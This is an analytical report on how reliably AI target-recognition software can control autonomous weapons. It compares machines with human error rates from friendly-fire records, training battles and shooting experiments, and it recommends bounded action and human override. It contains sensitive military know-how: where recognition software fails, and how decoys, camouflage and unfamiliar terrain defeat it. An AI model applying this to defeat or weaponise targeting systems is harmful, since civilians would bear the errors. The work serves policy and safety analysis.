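# How reliably AI can control autonomous weapons, and what to design for if reliability cannot be shown

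## What dependable machine control of a weapon means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Armed forces already own several kinds. Some air-defence systems can shoot down incoming rockets and aircraft by themselves, similar systems protect tanks from projectiles, and some loitering munitions (a cross between a missile and a drone) wait over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then fly into it. Most follow simple fixed rules and attack objects, not people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Artificial intelligence (AI), especially software that learns from examples to recognise what a camera sees, could allow weapons to select and attack targets that are harder to identify, in busier places. Whether it can do so as dependably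 as a trained person is a question of engineering and statistics, and also of law, because the law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects.

### Which weapons count

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for use in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, offers a workable one, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes engaging a target as a sequence of steps that ends with an attack on the intended target, so one engagement is one attack on one target, from selecting it to striking it. Human Rights Watch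 (2023) notes that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the edit seems to change little.

Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so even a very crude device can qualify. A 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's own, very similar definition.

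Two related kinds of weapon are not autonomous in this sense. With a remotely piloted weapon, such as an armed drone, an operator picks the target and fires, even if the aircraft flies and navigates by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile that homes in on the tank its operator chose. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of target does not, even if the type is a single model of tank.

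That clause determines how to classify an example this report will use repeatedly. A commander launches a loitering munition with software that recognises armoured vehicles. Its task is to search a square of ground 10 km on each side for 30 minutes and attack any enemy armoured vehicle it finds. The commander knows the search area, the type of target and the time limit, but not which vehicle the munition will hit, or exactly where or when. This is an autonomous weapon because "armoured vehicles" is a type of target. If a scout had reported six tanks on a road and an operator had launched the same munition at that column, it would have been semi-autonomous.

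A false engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack or that the law protects, such as a strike on a bus, a friendly vehicle or a tank whose crew is visibly surrendering. This could happen because the situation can change within the thirty minutes. A bus at 40 km/h crosses the whole square in fifteen minutes, so the munition may encounter people and vehicles that were not there when the commander studied the area before launch.

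### Three places for a person

A person can approve each attack. For example, a munition might find a vehicle, send back a picture and wait for an operator to approve the attack. Soldiers and officials call this a human "in the loop", and it makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The ICRC describes sentry guns at some borders that detect and select people by themselves but need a human's authorisation to fire.

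A person can instead supervise with a veto, or "on the loop", so that the munition attacks unless someone stops it. The two arrangements may look almost identical on a screen, but if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, the attack is blocked under the rule of approval and goes ahead under the veto. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, one that lets operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In 2019, almost all the autonomous weapons that the ICRC knew of had a real-time supervisor of this kind.

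A person can also set the task in advance and leave the rest to the machine. The person still chooses the area, the time window and the target type, so the common name for this, "out of the loop", understates their role. But all of that control comes before launch. American policy permits this. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this by assessing the setting and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own.

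It is hard to say how many weapons in the field work this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. It seems clear from their account that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is routine in Ukraine.

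The definition itself is also disputed. Bondar and Mande want it to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because they think the decision to strike is moving to that software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing terms but update them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive.

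### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliability is a measure of how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of what the system will do in a particular situation. A user may have narrow predictability, which is understanding how a weapon works, without broad predictability, which is being able to foresee the outcome of using it.

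An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable, if it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and it is predictable in the narrow sense, because everyone knows the rule it follows. But the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or in which year. That ignorance led to so many civilian casualties that states banned the weapon by treaty in 1997. A radar-hunting munition poses the same problem, since its user does not know which radar it will attack or who will be nearby.

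The loitering munition over its square has this problem even if its software never errs, because a tank it correctly identifies may be parked beside a clinic. Software that has learned from examples is also less predictable in the narrow sense, because its developers did not write the rule it follows and often cannot state it.

Reliability, for its part, is a number only after someone has fixed the conditions. As a formula:

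R(t, e, u) = P(no failure | task t, environment e, user u)

"Failure" also needs a definition. The U.S. Department of Defense counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, jamming, a decoy or an unexpected situation. It adds that minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A munition that never fires never attacks the wrong target, but it is useless. A claim of "99 per cent reliable" therefore means little unless we know whether the other one per cent is tanks the weapon failed to hit or civilian buses it hit by mistake.

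### Wood's argument

The ethicist Nathan Wood uses the conditions in that formula against critics of autonomous weapons, among whom he lists Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow and Human Rights Watch. They argue, roughly, that the law forbids attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and that nobody can direct an unreliable weapon in that way. They conclude that nobody may use autonomous weapons, because these will not reliably tell fighters from civilians.

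In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. A rifle jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert, where a sandstorm can make a dependable rifle undependable within an hour. The user matters as much as the environment. A trained marine keeps sand out of the breech and will get better results in a desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. People also differ in how well they can predict a system, just as a dog's owner can foresee what the dog will do when a stranger cannot. Wood holds that nobody can rely on a system that nobody can predict, so reliability must vary with the user for this reason too.

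He then distinguishes malfunction from what he calls "predictable misbehavior". An anti-radiation missile locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, it has done what its design implies, and the fault lies with whoever fired it into an area containing both kinds.

Wood concludes from this that one should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than a machine's score with a human's. The comparison should count the whole crew, since a robotic rifleman needs at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armourer. His most favourable case is an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a tightly bounded area and a short time. He argues that artillery crews who shell a trench make no fresh judgement between shells,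 so it is unclear why the machine's operators should have to. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue more broadly that an objection to one military system often does not apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean.

This argument works against a blanket claim such as "autonomous weapons are unreliable", which covers every task, place and user, because the trench is a plausible exception. But the argument supplies no value of R for any use, and it makes the values harder to get. If reliability belongs to a combination of conditions, a good result in temperate forest is little evidence of reliability in a desert town. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of crew training make sixty combinations for one target type, and the enemy's actions add more.

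The rifle example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a marine can clear a jam in the middle of a fight. The crew of a loitering munition sent out on a preset task cannot correct a fault after launch. They used their skill in choosing the square and half hour, and the software has to handle whatever happens after that without them.

A further difficulty is that users can predict misbehaviour only if they can know the rule behind it. An officer can learn in a minute that a missile homes on the strongest radio source, and keep it away from airports. A recognition program trained on many pictures has no rule that simple, so the officer may not know which places to avoid. Wood anticipates this objection and answers that combat dogs and human soldiers are also opaque, yet reliable. That is a fair point, but trust in an opaque dog is justified by a long record of its behaviour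 under similar conditions. The dispute is over whether anyone can assemble such a record for a weapon before its first war.

Not all critics make the blanket claim either. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law in "all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". Wood's trench arguably fits that description, so his argument mostly shifts the question to individual uses rather than answering it. That is still useful, because people can test a question about one munition over one square.

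### What "human-level" would have to mean

Human-level control means that a machine's engagement decisions are at least as dependable as those of trained people given the same task. With Wood's correction, the comparison includes the crews and equipment on both sides, operating on the same ground. The result depends heavily on which human alternative is used. A munition that sometimes picks the wrong vehicle may be better than an artillery barrage across the same area but worse than a drone pilot who watches each target on video.

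Even after we decide what to compare the machine with, average performance can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition identifies vehicles correctly 99 per cent of the time in open country and 80 per cent of the time near villages, and that 95 per cent of its encounters happen in open country. Its average is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 80, or about 98 per cent. A human crew that scores 97 per cent in both places has a lower average but is far safer near villages, where the civilians are. Worst-case performance is therefore a separate question, and it matters more in war because an enemy who learns where the software is weak will make sure it has to operate there.

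Evidence for either figure is a separate question, because a munition might be as good as its crew without anyone being able to know it. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input, or even tell what share of the possible outputs they have covered, so any figure they report is an estimate.

Much of the disagreement over reliability is about what to do until it can be shown. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The ICRC wants states to agree limits on autonomy and to specify how much human control each use requires. The U.S. Department of Defense relies on testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected against an adversary who adapts. Bondar and Mande, at CSIS, argue that waiting also carries risks while Russia learns from every engagement, and that American forces should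 begin experimenting in their own exercises. AI developers have also joined the argument. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Designers can also make a weapon depend less on its software's judgement. They assume that the munition will at some point mistake a tractor for a tank. Bounded action limits the targets, area, time and number of attacks, whatever the AI computes. Human override lets a person stop or change an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. Recoverability is the ability to detect an error, stop its spread and return the weapon, or the whole force, to a safe state.

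## How reliable people are at the same task

Showing that a machine matches trained people at choosing targets requires knowing how often those people make mistakes. There seems to be no published error rate for people doing the loitering munition's task of finding enemy armoured vehicles among other traffic. The nearest evidence comes from friendly-fire records, mock battles and shooting experiments, and much of it measures something other than errors per decision.

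### Friendly fire as a share of casualties

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a false engagement in which people mistakenly attack their own side. It killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent, according to *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Including the wounded, it caused 107 of 615 casualties, or 17 per cent, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*.

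Friendly fire's share of American deaths depends on how many Americans the enemy kills as well as on how well troops identify targets, so a share of about a fifth does not mean that troops picked the wrong target about a fifth of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army makes 10,000 attacks and that 50 of them each kill one of its own soldiers. Its error rate is 0.5 per cent. If the enemy kills another 100 of its soldiers, friendly fire accounts for a third of its deaths, but if the enemy kills 4,950, friendly fire accounts for 1 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that if only Americans are shooting, friendly fire is the only way for Americans to get killed.

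The Center for Army Lessons Learned preferred to divide the 107 by all the casualties American forces inflicted, which it put conservatively at 20,000 on the enemy side. That gives about 0.5 per cent. This is closer to an error rate, but it still counts casualties rather than decisions. One shell can wound ten people, while a tank crew that looks at ten vehicles and fires at none adds nothing to the count.

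The count of friendly-fire casualties is also uncertain. American officers long put friendly fire at under 2 per cent of casualties, a figure from a 1982 study of 269 incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. A later estimate, in Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003), was 10 to 15 per cent of all Americans killed or wounded in twentieth-century wars, or 177,000 to 250,000 people. Better detection explains part of the high share in 1991. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so a quick test showed which wrecks American tanks had hit by mistake. In the Second World War, the shooter and the victim might never have learned of such a mistake.

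These mistakes continue. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026. Newsday's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an F-16 went down on 4 December after "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's current term for "friendly fire", by another American aircraft. Neither case comes with a count of the correct decisions crews made in the same weeks. Friendly-fire figures also leave out civilians, the law's main concern.

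### Mock battles

Data from the U.S. Army's National Training Center come closer to measuring an error rate. Vehicles there fight with lasers instead of shells, and a computer records each hit and, when it can, who fired. In a RAND Corporation study, *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, Goldsmith (1986) searched the records of 83 of these battles and found 18 cases in which a vehicle "killed" one from its own side. The computer often could not match a hit to a shooter, so Goldsmith could estimate only that friendly fire caused 1 to 3 per cent of vehicle losses.

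That figure is also a share of losses, whereas Goldsmith's artillery figures are a rate per attack. In 116 battles, task forces fired an average of 26.7 artillery missions each. About 33 per cent of these missions struck on or near the enemy and 3.6 per cent landed on friendly forces, or roughly one bad mission for every nine useful ones. For tanks and other direct-fire weapons, the Center for Army Lessons Learned reports a later Army study in which as many as 10.9 per cent of attempted engagements were against friendly forces under some conditions. Friendly-fire rates were three times as high in attack as in defence. Crews took fewer shots beyond 2,000 metres, but a larger proportion of those shots were at their own side. Even one army on one training ground therefore has no single human error rate for AI to match, as Wood's argument about conditions would lead us to expect.

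Goldsmith judged that half of the 18 kills would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known the position of a single isolated vehicle. In the remaining sixth, the friendly vehicle was so close to the enemy that only an electronic identification device would have helped. In one case, a tank fired twelve times in two minutes at a friendly tank withdrawing towards it before destroying it. A machine with an accurate map of friendly positions might therefore avoid many human errors without being any better at recognising a tank, but the map would not help it identify civilian vehicles such as buses.

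### Experiments on the decision to shoot

Experiments can also count the decisions not to shoot. In the realistic simulations used in *Heart rate of fire*, participants shot someone who was not hostile in about 20 per cent of runs, whether or not the scene also contained a real threat. The rate was lower, at 4 runs in 68, in scenarios with what the researchers call fluid hostility. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants faced role players before a training course. All 24 shot the armed attacker, six shot an aggressive unarmed person, and two shot a passive unarmed person.

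Police officers did no better in *A Reasonable Officer*, where 28 per cent of participants made at least one lethal error, most often by shooting a bystander who had pulled out a phone to film. More training and longer service were associated with higher odds of another error, shooting a person who held a knife but threatened only self-harm. "Trained people" is therefore a less definite standard than it sounds. However, researchers design such scenes to be difficult, so these percentages are not estimates of how often soldiers shoot the wrong person in war.

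The munition's task is more like that of a helicopter crew. The U.S. Army Research Institute tested whether crews could identify armoured vehicles at 3,000 to 4,000 metres, and looked for training methods that would bring their accuracy close to 100 per cent. In another of the institute's experiments, the distance at which observers detected a vehicle's distinguishing features seemed to depend on their willingness to take risks rather than their experience.

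Willingness to take risks matters because an observer can err in two directions, by attacking a friend or by sparing an enemy. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two apart from the readiness to shoot. They measure the ability with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of enemies that a person shoots, F is the proportion of friends they shoot, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A gunner who shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends has a d′ of about 2.6. If the same gunner becomes more willing to shoot but no worse at telling friends from enemies, they might shoot 97 per cent of enemies and 25 per cent of friends.

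In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel distinguished friends from foes less well when the images were unclear. They also leaned towards shooting, so they hit more enemies and more friends. The threat of an electric shock did not change how well they distinguished the two, but it made them decide sooner and with less confidence.

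### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the evidence in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and concluded that the data Aegis collected were accurate.

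The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off. After an earlier attack on another American ship, new rules had made clear that commanders could fire before being fired on.

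The sensors showed an aircraft climbing and heading towards the ship. It was inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor, though 3 or 4 miles from the centre line, and it emitted no radar signals that might identify it. Its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, was sending a Mode III reply, which both civilian and military aircraft use. None of this showed whether it was an airliner or a fighter.

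Shortly after take-off, a crew member queried the aircraft and saw a Mode II code, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was not sending that code. The reply may have come from a different aircraft, because the crew member had pointed the query at the Bandar Abbas area and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. The crew member announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

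The crew then radioed warnings and got no reply. According to Snopes, they made four calls on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airline pilot was most likely to answer.

Captain Rogers, the commanding officer, had less than five minutes to decide and wanted to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles. When it was between 12 and 15 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, although it was still climbing. Three others in the control room also believed it was descending, perhaps because they had heard the first report, but the investigators never found a satisfactory explanation. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

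Crowe argued that neither mistake was decisive, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. This is a generous reading from someone who had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. But if he is right, a computer that read the altitude perfectly and followed the same rules might also have fired on the airliner.

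Expectation misled another crew in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier and hit one. The Gettysburg's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and took the jets for Houthi missiles. Equipment had failed as well. The sailors on watch did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. These investigators, unlike Crowe, held that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available. (Crews can also defer to a machine's own wrong label, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003, but that is mainly a problem for human override.)

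### Arkin's argument

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines may come to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that this could reduce civilian casualties even if the machines are imperfect. Much of his argument depends on machines not needing to protect themselves. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A machine can wait until it is more certain, and if it waits too long, its owner loses only equipment.

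This works better for some weapons than others. Crowe's defense of Rogers was that the captain had a ship and crew to protect and very little time. A computer controlling the same missiles would have had the same crew to protect, so there would still have been pressure to fire early. A loitering munition carries nobody, so it can let a doubtful vehicle go, but a commander whose troops are facing tanks may still want it to attack on weak evidence. The absence of fear makes a cautious threshold easier to adopt, but someone still has to choose the threshold. The electric-shock experiment also suggests that removing fear would do more to allow extra time than to improve identification, although a shock in a laboratory is a poor substitute for combat.

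Another objection is that a low average error rate can hide errors that no person would make. Human errors are more common in poor visibility and along the boundaries between units, so commanders know when to take extra care. Software might fail in clear daylight on a vehicle that any soldier would recognise, when nobody expects a mistake, and every copy might fail in the same way. This seems a good reason to distrust averages, but a weaker reason to prefer people. A strange error is no worse for its victim than a familiar one, and human errors can also be alarming, as when a crew fires twelve times at its own side's tank.

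People can also do things that a test of target recognition doesn't measure. A soldier may notice that a tank's crew has climbed out with their hands up, while a munition that looks for armoured vehicles could identify the tank correctly and still attack it unlawfully. A soldier can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Arkin's side can answer that soldiers often obey unlawful orders, and that engineers could program a machine to refuse them. But whoever controls the software could remove that refusal from a whole fleet at once, whereas a commander who wants a massacre has to find soldiers willing to carry it out. It is hard to know how much weight to give these abilities, because refused orders and recognised surrenders rarely appear in statistics.

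### What better data would look like

Militaries investigate accidents much more than ordinary decisions. They hold an inquiry when a missile hits the wrong aircraft, but usually not when a crew hesitates and correctly holds its fire. The causes of mistakes are also difficult to separate. Syms (2008) lists equipment, terrain, weather, plans, training, expectation, stress and fatigue among the influences on identification in combat, and adds that attempts in the early 1990s to simulate battles with friendly fire were largely unsuccessful. Countries could pool their records to get more cases, though Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) describe barriers to this.

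It would be better to test crews and software in the same trial on an instrumented range, where the organisers know what every vehicle is. For each vehicle that comes into view, they would record its identity and distance, the visibility, what the crew had been told beforehand, how long the decision took and whether the crew fired. Recording the decisions to hold fire matters as much as recording the shots, because nobody can calculate an error rate per decision without them.

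The mix of targets also matters. The shooting drill in *Examining cognition in action* showed each participant 25 images of armed people and five of unarmed people, for one second each. With only five unarmed people, a single mistake changes a participant's error rate on them by 20 percentage points, and someone who has seen mostly threats has reason to expect another. Most of the vehicles in the munition's square might be buses, lorries and tractors, so most of the vehicles in its trial should be too. A few of the tanks in the trial should have crews who are trying to surrender.

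## How target recognition works and where it fails

A munition that attacks a tank by itself goes through a series of steps, from taking a picture to steering into the vehicle. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the last step, and the munition may steer accurately into the wrong vehicle.

### From sensor to strike

A munition's sensor turns light, heat or radar echoes into a grid of numbers. For a camera, the numbers are the brightness of each pixel. Darkness, fog, rain and distance all reduce the information in the grid. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view covers a width of about 730 metres at a distance of 1 km, so a tank 7 metres long spans about 18 pixels. At 2 km, the tank spans only about nine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens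 of interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the range of target recognition in Ukraine at about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 km in the best conditions. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes.

Detection marks the regions of an image that may contain a target, usually with a box around each. It can miss a tank under a tree or put a box around a shed. Classification then scores each box for every type of object on a fixed list. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, treats these as the two key stages, although some software does both in one pass. Developers train the software by adjusting it until its answers match the labels on a set of images. According to CSIS, the list for ZIR, a Ukrainian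 add-on for drones, includes infantry, civilian cars, artillery and tanks. A classifier can confuse two types on its list, and it has no correct answer for an object that is not on the list, such as a combine harvester.

Tracking links the boxes in successive frames, so that the munition follows one vehicle instead of starting again with each frame. It outputs a position and a predicted path. The track can jump to another vehicle when two pass close together, or end when the target drives behind trees. Simpler guidance software in Ukraine locks on to a patch of pixels, which a shadow can change. The Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, has software that can recognise the vehicle itself as it passes through shade.

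A rule then uses these inputs to determine whether the weapon may attack. The loitering munition's rule might be to attack if the score for "armoured vehicle" is above 90 per cent, the position is inside the square and the thirty minutes have not run out. Engineers can check such a rule line by line, which they cannot do with the classifier, but a correct rule can still permit a wrong attack if its inputs are wrong. If jamming has shifted the munition's satellite position by 3 km, the munition can satisfy the rule while attacking outside the square. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones avoid this by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. People can also supply part of the rule as a map. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone relied on a human-drawn map when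 it chose and bombed a target.

Finally, terminal guidance uses the track to steer the drone during the last part of the flight. The Fourth Law's drone flies the last 500 metres by itself, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds. The drone may miss, or it may hit its target and also harm people in a bus that has since pulled up beside it.

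### New places and new angles

Recognition software usually does well on images like those it was trained on and worse on others, even when the difference would not matter to a person. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also warns that repeatedly tuning a system for one test site can make it worse elsewhere.

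Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much accuracy can drop in unfamiliar places. Shaya trained a neural network to distinguish 40 civilian vehicle models in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network identified the right model in 96.8 per cent of new images from the same places, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from a factory, a city and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

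To find out why, Shaya blanked out parts of the images and retrained the network. With the vehicle hidden, the network still identified the vehicle model correctly 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in the new ones. It had learned to use the ground as a clue. With the ground hidden instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. Removing the background therefore helped, but it solved only a small part of the problem.

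In Shaya's tests, networks also did worse as the downward viewing angle moved further from those in their training images. They averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A munition that circles an area and then dives may view the same vehicle from several angles in one attack.

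Damaged and modified vehicles are a related problem because developers may have no pictures of a tank with missing side plates or a home-made cage on its roof. Shaya's closest result concerns gaps in the training library. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4 per cent when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. When only a few types lacked such images, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network assigned most of their images to the types that had training images at that angle. An army that adds many new pictures of enemy tanks but none of local tractors might therefore make its software more likely to label a tractor as a tank.

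These percentages are not false engagement rates. Telling 40 models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two makes of truck would harm nobody if neither were a target. The networks also used radar rather than video. But the score of 96.8 per cent did not indicate that performance could fall to 22.8 per cent, and a weapon's trial results could likewise fail to reveal such a drop.

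Even a model that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, likewise found no method that coped with all the changes in conditions. Retraining on local data seems more promising, but it takes time. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone or missile, according to CSIS.

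### Decoys and camouflage

Unlike weather, an enemy will deliberately try to fool the munition. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, and CSIS lists these among the main obstacles to target recognition. CSIS also reports that AI can identify decoys that deceive the human eye. Both could be true, since software may detect details that a tired operator misses and still misidentify a decoy designed to fool software. There seem to be no public figures for how often either happens.

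Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Decoys cause false engagements, but striking a decoy in an empty field wastes only a munition. Civilians are in more danger when an enemy moves troops in ordinary vans, because developers might respond by adding vans to the target list, and the software would then also flag vans carrying families as targets.

Deception also makes error rates from trials less informative, because they apply only if the objects in the war resemble those in the trial. An enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it again until the developers retrain the software. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently for this reason, so any accuracy figure from this war may soon be out of date.

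### Confidence scores

An obvious safeguard is to attack only when the software is confident, but the score on the screen may not mean what it appears to mean. A typical classifier computes a raw number z for each type on its list and converts these into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = e^z(i) / [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)]

With raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus", the formula gives "tank" 94 per cent. The percentages for the listed types always add up to 100, even if the object is none of them. If it is really a combine harvester, the 94 per cent means only that the software found it more like a tank than like a truck or a bus. Adding an "unknown" type helps. But the software has to learn that type from examples too, and developers can't collect examples of everything.

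A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that 90 per cent of the objects with a score of 90 per cent for "tank" are tanks. Testers can check this by grouping objects with similar scores and counting the tanks in each group, but the result may not hold elsewhere. For example, perhaps 2 in 100 of the objects that pass the 90 per cent threshold in a trial on open ground are not tanks, while in an unfamiliar town it might be 40 in 100 with the same scores. Manufacturers do not seem to have published calibration figures for the recognition software in weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust such a threshold.

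### How rare targets produce false alarms

Even software that performs exactly as its maker promises can be wrong about half the time it nominates a target. Suppose the munition's camera passes over 1,000 objects in its square, of which 20 are lawful targets. The software detects 95 per cent of the targets and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of everything else. It correctly nominates 19 of the 20 targets. It also nominates 2 per cent of the other 980 objects, or about 20 of them. As a formula, with H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the proportion of objects that are targets:

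Share of nominations that are correct = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)] = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0196) ≈ 49 per cent

If the munition encounters the objects in random order and attacks the first one it nominates as a target, it has about an even chance of attacking the wrong one. Adding forty decoys that the software mistakes for targets half the time would lower the share of correct nominations to about 32 per cent.

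The result depends heavily on p, the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were tanks, the same software would nominate 475 correctly and 10 wrongly, so 98 per cent of its nominations would be right. A good result on a range with many tanks is therefore weak evidence that the software's nominations would be right in a square full of traffic.

A stricter threshold makes the weapon much safer, if its commander can accept missing four tanks instead of one. On the measure used in the shooting experiments, the software in this example has a d′ of about 3.7. If its designers keep that d′ but cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, it will detect about 79 per cent of the targets. It then nominates 16 tanks and two other objects, so 89 per cent of its nominations are correct. This supports Arkin's point that a machine can hold its fire, provided the threshold works as well in the new place as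 it did in the trial.

Requiring two looks to agree before declaring a target reduces false alarms less than it would if the looks were independent, because a tractor that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. With independent looks, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would fall to 0.04 per cent.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. CSIS gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6 per cent. If that is a percentage of alerts, nearly every alert is right. If it is a percentage of harmless sounds, about 45 per cent of alerts would be wrong, assuming that threats are as rare as the tanks in the square and that Zvook detects 95 per cent of threats. False alarms would do less harm with Zvook than with a munition, because Ukrainian forces use Zvook's alerts to decide when to switch on a radar.

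A human crew with the same detection and false-alarm rates would make just as many mistakes. Crews often avoid the problem by searching where a scout or another drone has already reported a tank, which raises the base rate.

### What drones in Ukraine show

Most of the AI in Ukraine's small attack drones handles the final approach to the target. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it through its camera, finds a target and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target and flies the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. These weapons are semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. In a test that NPR describes, a pilot selected an old car on a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

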